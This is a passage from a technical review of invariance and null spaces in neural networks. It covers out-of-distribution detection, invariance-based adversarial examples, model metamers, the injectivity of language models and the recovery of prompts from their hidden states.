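A constraint such as spectral normalisation may be unnecessary if one measures distances at a layer before the features collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the share of variation in each layer's outputs that was within classes, and counted a layer as collapsed when this share fell below 20 percent. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, the features collapsed earlier, but some intermediate layers still separated the classes well and had not collapsed.

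They then trained networks on handwritten digits and used feature density to detect pictures of clothing. A ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with or without normalisation, and also when they used features from an intermediate layer, so the task was too easy to show which method was better. For VGG-16, which has no skip connections, using the intermediate layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. Early layers often have more outputs than the image has pixels, so they need not have a null space. But the method compresses the chosen layer to fewer dimensions before measuring density, which can reintroduce a null space.

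Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards its centre, the opposite of a distance constraint. The penalty improved classification but lowered the average detection score from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence about truly unfamiliar inputs because the difference is small and the detector's calibration used images of house numbers, one of the kinds of image in the test.

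Recent papers still report good results for SNGP. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates it equal to an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that it assigned higher uncertainty to unfamiliar medical images than an ordinary network did. But SNGP changes the last layer as well as adding the constraint, so neither result shows that preserving distances is responsible for its performance.

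The last layer can also cause a model to miss unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million, it was as low there as near the data. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random functions, so enough data determines their weights and lowers the uncertainty everywhere, including in the gap.

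In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets with artificial targets, for which they could compute the correct uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. This success may not carry over to images, because tables usually have far fewer columns than photographs have pixels, and a network at least as wide as its table need not have null directions.

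Unfamiliar images can also be close to familiar ones in pixel distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats largely overlapped. Preserving pixel distances would probably help little here, since a photograph of a cat can be as close in pixels to a photograph of a dog as to one of another cat.

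Li, Lu and colleagues tested how much information the features contained by training linear classifiers on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this. Even for DINOv2, a large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, distance-based detection improved by more than 10 points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in feature space. The useful directions depended on the unfamiliar images, so a detector could not have chosen them in advance.

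## When people see a difference that the features do not

The ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. This is a failure if the network is meant to detect unfamiliar images, but it does no harm if the network only has to tell cats from trucks. Every classifier has to discard some differences. A handwritten 7 is a 7 whether its stroke is thick or thin, so a network can compute features that do not change with thickness. Even a large null space therefore does not prove that the network has made an error. Invariance is harmful only if the right answer changes while the features stay the same.

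### Who decides the right answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the source of right answers an oracle. It is a function o that gives every input its true label, and in practice it stands for what people would call the image. A change to an input is semantic if it changes this label and a nuisance if it doesn't. Let G(x) be whichever output of the network we are studying: the features, the logits or the predicted class. Then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

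G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

In the familiar kind of adversarial example it is the other way round: the predicted class changes although the true label does not.

Whether a null direction is harmful depends on the task. A path from a poodle to a terrier is harmless if the labels are "dog" and "cat", but harmful if the labels are breeds. By this definition, even the perturbations Chen and colleagues call harmless are harmful if people would label the altered image differently.

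### The same mistake from two starting points

A classifier with a simple null space shows how the two kinds of error are related. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. A perfect classifier compares the point's length with a threshold between the two radii. The paper's classifier does the same but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, so ten directions are null at every input. On average, those ten coordinates account for 2 percent of a random point's squared length, and the classifier gets nearly every test point right.

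If we take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores until the point's length is 1.3, the point moves to the outer sphere. The classifier is too invariant because its calculation uses only the other 490 coordinates, which have not changed, so it still classifies the point as "inner".

A second search starts from a point on the outer sphere and moves along that sphere, shifting length from the 490 coordinates into the ten, until the length that counts drops below the threshold. The classifier then switches to "inner" although the right answer is still "outer", so it is too sensitive to the change. Yet both searches end at a point on the outer sphere with unusually large values in the ten coordinates. The last image on the path from the goose to the terrier can likewise count as an error of either too much or too little sensitivity.

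The starting point still matters when we look for errors. Moving along the inner sphere never produces a mistake, because the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses can't have a length above 1 there. Changing only the other ten coordinates of a point on the outer sphere rarely moves it to the inner sphere, because the 490 usually have a length above 1 already. Someone who tried only one kind of search on one sphere could conclude that this classifier has no faults.

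If G is only the predicted class and x* may be any distance from x, the definition describes only ordinary test error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an attacker could then pair any correctly classified 8 with any other digit that the network misclassifies as an 8. To go beyond test error, the definition must either require more than an equal class, as Jacobsen and colleagues do by keeping every logit equal, or limit the distance, as Tramèr and colleagues do.

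### Recombining two images

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network with an exact inverse so that they could keep all the logits equal. Their fully invertible RevNet turns n input numbers into n output numbers. For C classes, the first C outputs are the logits, and the network classifies by these alone. The remaining n − C outputs contain everything else about the image. On ImageNet, the network's error rate was 29.5 percent, between VGG19 (28.7) and ResNet-18 (30.4), though ResNet-50 did better at 24.7.

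Write F for the network, s(x) for the logits of an image x, and r(x) for the rest of its output. Given two images x and x′, the recombined image is

F⁻¹(s(x), r(x′))

This image has exactly the logits of x, and finding it takes no small steps or correction. Replacing r(x′) with other numbers gives all the other images with those logits. So if pixel values are unbounded, the level set of the logits is a single connected surface with n − C dimensions, and changing r(x) gradually into r(x′) traces a null curve along it. In an ordinary network, the level set can have separate parts, which can stop a null-space path.

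Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on two 100-dimensional spheres with radii 1 and 10, on which the trained network was 100 percent accurate. In a plane through a data point and its recombined version, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

With digits and photographs, the recombined image looked like x′, the image that supplied the unused numbers. Its logits were those of x, so all 1,000 ImageNet confidences stayed the same while the visible subject changed. Gradient descent on a standard ResNet-152 also produced pairs of images with nearly the same logits but visibly different subjects, so the failure doesn't come from the invertible design. These experiments fix 10 or 1,000 logits, which is easier than fixing all the features of an ordinary classifier. The paper presents the results as example images, in which the change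 of subject is obvious without a study of viewers.

### Evidence that the logits leave out

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. Their explanation uses mutual information. I(y; s) measures how much the logits s reduce our uncertainty about the label y. Because the network is invertible, it loses nothing, and the information in the image x splits exactly into two parts:

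I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; r | s)

The last term is the information about the label that the unused numbers r add once we know the logits. Cross-entropy rewards an increase in I(y; s). Once the logits predict the training labels almost perfectly, the last term is nearly zero, even if r alone contains plenty of evidence about the label. Suppose that a digit's shape and a single marker pixel each reveal its class. The logits can then depend on the pixel alone, and a null curve can change the shape. To test whether r contains such evidence, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the unused numbers of their digit network. It was more accurate than the logits.

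Their alternative loss trains this second classifier to predict the label from r, while the network learns to make that prediction fail. A further term encourages the logits and the unused numbers to vary independently. After this training, recombining two digits changed the style of the writing but not the digit, and the second classifier did poorly. The logits of both versions have a null space of exactly n − 10 dimensions at every input, so the new loss changed which differences between inputs lie along the null space without changing its size.

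To test the loss, they added an obvious clue to the training digits and removed it after training. In one dataset the clue was a marker pixel whose position gave the class, and in the other it was a background texture for each class. Training error was at most about 0.5 percent in every case. The table gives the percent error on digits without the marker and on digits with randomly assigned textures.

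| Network and loss | No marker pixel | Random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to almost 38 percentage points, but they compare a network trained with the new loss to the ResNet, which has a different design. The new loss improves the same network by about 22 points on the first test and 14 on the second. Even with the new loss, the network misread more than a third of the digits when a single pixel was removed.

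They also prove that the logits still contain all the available information about the label after a later change in the data if three conditions hold: r contains no information about the label during training, the change adds none, and r and s are not jointly more informative than they are separately. They state the theorem as "all the information there was before", which also requires the changed images to be as informative as the old ones. If the change replaces every image with pure noise, the three conditions hold but the images no longer contain any information about the label.

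### When a certificate protects the wrong label

When a network is both too sensitive and too invariant, fixing the first problem may not help with the second. Jacobsen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that a linear classifier's sensitivity depends on its largest singular values and its invariance on its smallest, so we can shrink the largest without changing the others. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust to small changes, but every input is in the same level set.

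Tramèr and colleagues show that training for robustness can make harmful invariance worse. Robust training pushes the network to give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of each training image. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image x that would make people label it differently. If ε is larger than ε*, the region around x contains an image with a different true label, and a successfully trained network must misclassify that image. If ε is smaller, the network may misclassify images further from x that people still label the same way. No choice of ε avoids both errors unless every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label.

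Simple distances between images do not have this property. In one of the paper's examples, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. Constructing a better distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because if images with the same label were always closer to each other than to the rest, we could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

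They tested the argument on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks were robust to large changes. For each test digit, they searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the test digit look more like it, within a fixed limit. The method doesn't use any particular network. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, 88 percent of the edits succeeded.

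One defence was mathematically proven to classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96 percent of the 100 automatically altered digits. Its labels matched people's on only 60 percent of those digits according to the paper's introduction, or 63 percent according to its results section. On the digits edited by hand, they matched on 12 percent. A classifier that always kept the original label would score about the same, since people changed their label for 37 percent of the automatically altered digits and 88 percent of the hand-edited ones. The proof is valid, but its definition of correct is the original label, whatever the altered digit looks like.

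On the altered digits whose label people had changed, every robust network agreed with people less often than an ordinary ResNet-18 did. With changes of up to 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33 percent of the images and a network trained on adversarial examples of that size agreed on none, but this comparison used only 21 images. A series of networks trained with limits from 0 to 0.4 provides more persuasive evidence, because agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1, which are too small to turn one digit into another, were more vulnerable than an undefended network.

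### Features that are too robust

A network can learn to be wrong about so many digits and still do well on the test set because the dataset contains hardly any images that would expose the error. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so a 3 that differs from a 5 by a few grey strokes doesn't occur.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple model of this. The true label is +1 or −1. The first input, x₁, is half the label and so fully determines it. The second input, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the real world. But the dataset's collectors removed unusual cases, so x₂ nearly always equals the label in the remaining data. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not x₂. Robust training with this limit therefore favours a classifier that uses x₂ alone.

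The Jacobian of that classifier's score has a zero in the column for x₁, so the only input that determines the oracle's label is now a null direction. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half behaves like x₂. This count helps predict whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although the amount of ink has little to do with being an 8.

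A classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether it is darker or brighter than 0.5, shows the same effect without any training. Jacobsen and colleagues give it as a worst case. Its Jacobian is zero wherever the derivative is defined. Most small changes to an image have no effect on the classifier, so it is highly robust by the usual measure. But a 1 with extra strokes in medium grey becomes identical to a plain 1 after the first step, even if people read it as a 4.

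Tramèr and colleagues also tried rotating and shifting the training digits in addition to adding adversarial noise. This breaks some of the accidental regularities. Training networks to withstand large changes became harder. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

All these results concern the predicted class within a limited distance of an image. The effect may be reversed for the features of images any distance apart. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others in which images with different labels but nearly equal outputs were easy to find for ordinary networks and hard to find for robust ones.

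### Model metamers

Tests with people support this. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that produces the same activations at some layer as a given natural image or sound.

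To make one, they start from white noise and run 24,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce the relative difference between its activations and those of the natural image. The match is never perfect, so they require the two sets of activations to be more alike, by three measures, than those of any of a million random pairs of training images. The network must also give both inputs the same class.

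People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". They were not asked to judge whether the metamer looked identical to the original, because a network trained to recognise objects need not preserve every shade. If the network discards only information that people also ignore when naming objects, its metamers should still be recognisable.

For all ten standard image networks in the first two experiments, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and ended near chance, which is about 6 percent with 16 choices. In comparable laboratory tests, people recognised 89 percent of natural images. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave the same result when people had to pick the spoken word from a list of 793. Networks trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture did no better.

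Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

The null space explains part of this. The search follows a gradient, so any noise the starting image has in null directions stays there until those directions change. But the starting noise is weak, with a standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and a person could recognise an object through it. The metamers are unrecognisable because the search matches the activations without producing a visible object. This probably works because ordinary networks respond strongly to patterns that look like noise to people, which also makes adversarial attacks possible. After adversarial training those patterns have less effect, and the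 search has to produce something that people can see.

Robustness can't be the whole explanation. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with about equal robustness. One filtered out high frequencies before each reduction in resolution, as the sampling theorem requires, and its metamers were much easier to recognise than the other's, mainly those from the middle layers. The low-pass filters that Smith and colleagues inserted into their networks had the related benefit of preventing low-frequency collisions.

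*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that change a great deal while a chosen unit's response stays the same. People classified these images better when they came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from a standard one. The adversarially trained network still had invariances that neither people nor other networks shared.

### Matching several networks, and networks for graphs

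Networks usually can't recognise metamers made for a different standard network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks recognised a metamer about as often as people did, which suggests that much of what a network discards is specific to that network. An image that has to match the original in several networks at once can't differ from it in ways that only one of them discards.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching between about four networks every ten steps of the search. They measured how often about 25 other networks assigned the resulting image its intended class. For metamers matched about four fifths of the way through the networks, the average was 0.42, compared with less than 0.2 in most of their earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks worked well, but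 groups of ordinary transformers did not. The study had no human participants and relies on the earlier finding that other networks are a good substitute for people. That finding came from metamers of single networks, so it may not hold for images designed to suit several networks.

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as articles linked by citations. They kept the links and searched for new node features that gave the same activations in the first layer. Across six designs and five datasets, the new features had a cosine similarity of 2 to 46 percent with the originals, but 82 to 99.9 percent of the predicted labels stayed the same. When they tried changing the links, they found no metamers, and even graphs almost identical to the original changed about a fifth of the labels.

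Xu and colleagues' first result is good evidence that the null space is large, but weak evidence that it is harmful. They describe the result as a mismatch with human intuition, but they had no oracle, and two lists of features can have little in common and still deserve the same label. If the search starts from random features and the first layer has a large null space, we should expect low similarity whether or not the network has learned the task well. Xu and colleagues themselves attribute the result to the size of the null space, and a score based largely on similarity rose when they widened the hidden layer from 16 to 64 numbers, which allows a higher rank.

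### Do such inputs ever occur?

A camera does not produce noise that matches the features of a dog. The classifier has to give such noise some label, and it is unclear which label would be right. Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes these cases because it requires people to agree that x* belongs to a different class. Feather and colleagues concede that many different functions fit the training data, so it isn't surprising that these functions disagree on other inputs.

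Most of the inputs that a network assigns to a class are probably noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random images and changed them until a CIFAR-10 classifier was at least 90% confident in a chosen class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. The contrast is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the random starting images already vary in all 3,072 dimensions. The set of all recognisable cats also has full dimension, since people still see a cat after a faint change to a photograph in any direction. But the experiment shows how easily noise can reach high confidence.

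Such inputs are also hard to use against a network the attacker can't inspect. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that large changes that preserve one network's output carry over to networks with other designs much less well than ordinary adversarial examples do.

Not all harmful collisions look like noise. The altered MNIST digits are legible, and the recombined photographs have recognisable subjects. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet objects. They looked for images that two robust classifiers confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes and mostly agreed with one another.

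Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the images made to divide it from another. The paper presents this as performance at chance, but an average near 50 percent was almost inevitable, because the two classifiers always disagree about such an image and exactly one of them agrees with any given person. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent. This is a real gap on images that people can name, but the images were chosen to be difficult for classifiers, and the test compares decisions instead of features.

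Unaltered photographs can also have nearly equal features. *Eyes Wide Shut* (2024) searched ImageNet and a large collection of web images for near-collisions in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It kept pairs whose CLIP features had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 features had one below 0.6. The search used DINOv2, a second network, in place of human judgments of whether the images looked different.

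Exact collisions are much rarer. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, tested NeuralHash, a network that Apple planned to use to recognise copies of known abuse images by their short codes. Among 1.43 million ImageNet photographs, two pairs of different pictures had identical codes. Dwyer gives the rate as 2 in 2 trillion, but the 2 trillion counts each pair twice, so the rate is about 2 in a trillion. Even these pairs need not have equal features, because the code is a rounded version of the network's output.

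So two unrelated photographs almost never have exactly the same features by accident, and anyone not facing an attacker can mostly ignore that possibility. Near-collisions are a more practical concern because they follow a pattern. The pairs of CLIP images led to a benchmark with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visible difference, including the direction an object faces, the number of objects, their colour and the viewpoint. A pair counts as correct only if the model matches both images to the right captions. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that raised CLIP's average score on this benchmark, so at least some of these differences were missing because of how CLIP was trained rather than because its features could not represent them.

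## Language models and other networks with discrete inputs

A null-space path needs an input that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Pixel values come close to this, but text does not, because a language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One token can be replaced with another, but there are no intermediate values between them.

The model replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of d numbers. The rest of the network is a continuous function of these embeddings, so small steps are possible there. A prompt of T tokens gives n = Td input numbers. The features are usually the last hidden state, the m = d numbers at the final position from which the model predicts the next token. The null space of the Jacobian therefore has at least (T − 1)d dimensions. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, that is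 at least 6,912 of the 7,680 input dimensions.

Most points in a language model's space of input embeddings correspond to no text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, which are isolated points in a space of 7,680 dimensions. A path along the Jacobian's null space leaves its starting prompt at the first step and will almost certainly never reach another. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that near every prompt there are two embedding sequences with equal features, but neither has to correspond to text.

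A single feature can even distinguish infinitely many isolated inputs. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + √2x₂

and allow only whole numbers as inputs. The direction (√2, −1) is null everywhere, so in the plane every level set is a line. Yet no two whole-number inputs have the same feature, because √2 would then be a ratio of whole numbers. Their features can still be very close. The input (99, −70) is 121 away from the origin, but its feature is only about 0.005, compared with 0 at the origin.

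### Why different prompts get different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that language models behave like this example. ("Injective" means one-to-one.) Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. It assumes that the vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite and that every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax, the smooth activation GELU, and layer normalisation with its small added constant qualify, but ReLU does not. The theorem also assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and that training consists of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions,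 with probability one, no two different prompts have the same last hidden state.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. We can rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, we can switch off the rest of the network so that the state is just that token's embedding and its position. If they differ earlier, we can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once.

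Training could give different prompts identical features only if gradient steps mapped a set of weights with positive volume into the measure-zero set where such collisions occur. A gradient step is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones, and its Jacobian is invertible except on a set of measure zero. Where the Jacobian is invertible, the step can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

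The example shows the main idea if we replace √2 with a weight a. Two different whole-number inputs have the same feature for at most one value of a, and that value is a ratio of whole numbers. A randomly drawn a is, with probability one, not such a ratio.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to the states at every layer and calls the finiteness of the prompt set crucial. Finiteness is needed to guarantee a positive smallest distance between features. In the example, different whole-number inputs can have features as close together as we like. The features would still differ for a countably infinite set of prompts, because a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero.

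The theorem is compatible with large null spaces because it fixes two prompts and varies the weights, while the null-space argument fixes the weights and varies the embeddings. The inputs that give the same last state as a prompt typically form a surface of (T − 1)d dimensions in embedding space. According to the theorem, this surface contains no other prompt, but it may pass very close to some.

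### Weights and states with finitely many digits

A computer can store only finitely many weights, and a finite set has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem guarantees nothing about any stored network. If the weight in the example is 1.414 instead of √2, the inputs (0, 0) and (707, −500) have exactly the same feature. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover low-precision training or hard clipping of weights or gradients.

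We can show by counting that some long prompts must collide. The last state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, which allows 2 to the power 65,536 different states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than states, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. As with stored images, we cannot tell from counting which prompts collide or whether any of them are sensible text.

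### How close the states come

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 passages of web text, encyclopaedia articles and computer code, which make about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found none. The table gives the smallest distances in four models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
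| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The increase from layer to layer does not mean that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found similar increases in other Llama and Qwen models, but they largely disappeared after dividing by the typical size of the states at each layer.

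In a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models. That figure is right for Gemma 3 1B, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary allows at most about 126 billion.

Von Strauss proves that no two prompts can collide if every state moves by less than half the smallest distance between two prompts' states. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to a grid therefore causes no collisions if the grid spacing is less than that smallest distance divided by √d. For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this limit is about 0.01. In experiments on 100,000 texts, rounding the states to 8 bits caused no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers.

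Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the states. A network with rounded weights can still produce finely graded states. They also write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance, but at 4 bits it rose only from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral. (These starting values differ from those in the table, so the smallest distance seems to depend on details of the test.)

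Two passages drawn at random usually differ in many tokens, so such tests are unlikely to find the closest pairs. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) constructs much closer pairs by repeating the last token of a sequence. It proves that, under certain conditions, the last states of the original and the extended sequence become arbitrarily close as the original gets longer. Eventually the difference is too small for floating-point numbers to represent. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis beyond repeated last tokens. This extension is harder for decoder-only models than for models in which every position sees the whole input, because changing an early token can strongly affect the positions just after it.

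Different short prompts can also produce hidden states that are close together. *TIDE* (2026) compared the hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model on sentences that differed in one token. For certain pairs of tokens, the states stayed close through all but the last few layers. The paper attributes this partly to rare tokens, whose embeddings receive too little training to become distinctive.

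### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own state, we should in principle be able to recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the states at all T positions of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the second position, and so on. This takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and SIPIT uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first.

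On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

However, SIPIT has an easier task than the theorem suggests, because it uses the states at all positions. These contain Td numbers, as many as the embeddings, so the Jacobian is square and its shape does not guarantee any null directions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

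A search through embedding space can fail to recover the prompt even when all the hidden states are known. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) varied an embedding continuously until it reproduced the state at one position of GPT-2 Small, then looked for a matching token among the embedding's nearest neighbours. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, this recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts in full. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, it recovered 97.5 percent. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised the figure to about 84 percent.

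Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Słowikowski and Majewski infer that the search runs into flat or nearly flat regions, where an embedding can be far from the right token and still give almost the right state. Near-null directions would create such regions, and they can exist even though different tokens always give different states. But Słowikowski and Majewski later attribute the remaining errors to how rarely the method checks real tokens, not to the shape of the search space. The singular values of the map from one embedding to its state would help decide between these explanations.

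### What "invertible" means

A language model can be one-to-one even if its activation functions and normalisation layers are not, because a function that merges some inputs can still be one-to-one on the inputs it actually receives. Layer normalisation, for example, loses information only if two prompts produce lists that differ in exactly the ways it removes. *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post named after the paper, gives "this is nonsense" as the immediate reaction to its title, since those components are not one-to-one.

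The more serious disagreement is about the word "invertible". In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) points out that an invertible model, in the strict mathematical sense, must be one-to-one and reach every possible output, and ordinary language models don't reach every output. Nearly every model meets the weaker requirement of giving different outputs on a finite set of inputs. Badger therefore calls a model invertible only if its inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 96 hours on one V100 graphics card.

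Ordinary language models do badly by this standard. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token passages from a transformer's last state. The decoders recovered 5.0 percent of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7 percent from an untrained one. When the transformer and decoder were trained together to reproduce the passage, the decoder recovered 43 percent of the tokens in 512-token passages and 95 percent in 256-token passages.

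Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also applies to random weights, so the untrained transformer's states can identify every prompt and still be almost useless to a decoder. Badger concludes that the states of language models contain little information about the input, while Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a method fails to recover information, the information is still there. Badger's results show only that decoders of this kind could not extract it. Still, information that depends on minute differences between states may be of little use, even to the later layers of the network.

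*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities. The theorem does not extend to the text a model writes, since many different questions have the answer "yes".

### Decoding a null-space path into words

Benfenati and colleagues tried to turn null directions in embedding space into alternative sentences. They used a hate speech detection version of BERT, an older language model that processes the whole sentence at once. They ran SiMEC for 1,000 steps on each of eight sentences, moving the embeddings of chosen tokens along null directions. They limited the resulting embeddings to the range of ordinary ones and passed them through a version of BERT that predicts missing words. They used the five most likely words at each changed position to make five new sentences, which they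 classified.

The confidence in the original class stayed roughly constant along the path, although some of the new sentences changed class. A comparison algorithm, SiMExp, which moves along directions with non-zero singular values, lowered the confidence more. However, SiMExp's default steps are twice as long relative to 1/σ₁, which may explain part of the difference. A better control would use random directions with steps of the same length. The classifier has only a few outputs and thousands of embedding coordinates, so random directions are almost entirely null and might preserve the confidence as well as SiMEC does.

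Whatever the comparison shows, a null curve keeps the output constant only for the exact embeddings on it, so the guarantee does not extend to the decoded sentences. Limiting the embeddings to a range moves them off the curve, and replacing them with words moves them again, by a distance unrelated to the step length. This second move will generally have a component outside the null space. The decoder also selects words that fit the sentence, not those with the nearest embeddings, and four of the five sentences use words to which it assigns a lower probability. If it returns the original word, the prediction stays the same for a trivial reason. Benfenati and colleagues say that steps and decoded sentences do not correspond one to one, and that they mainly study the embedding space.

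### Binary inputs

We can count and search for collisions between discrete inputs, even though we can't reach them by moving continuously through input space. Suppose a layer takes n inputs, each 1 or −1, multiplies them by a random m-by-n matrix, and turns each of the m results into 1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2ᵐ possible outputs, so if m is smaller than n, at least two inputs must give the same output.

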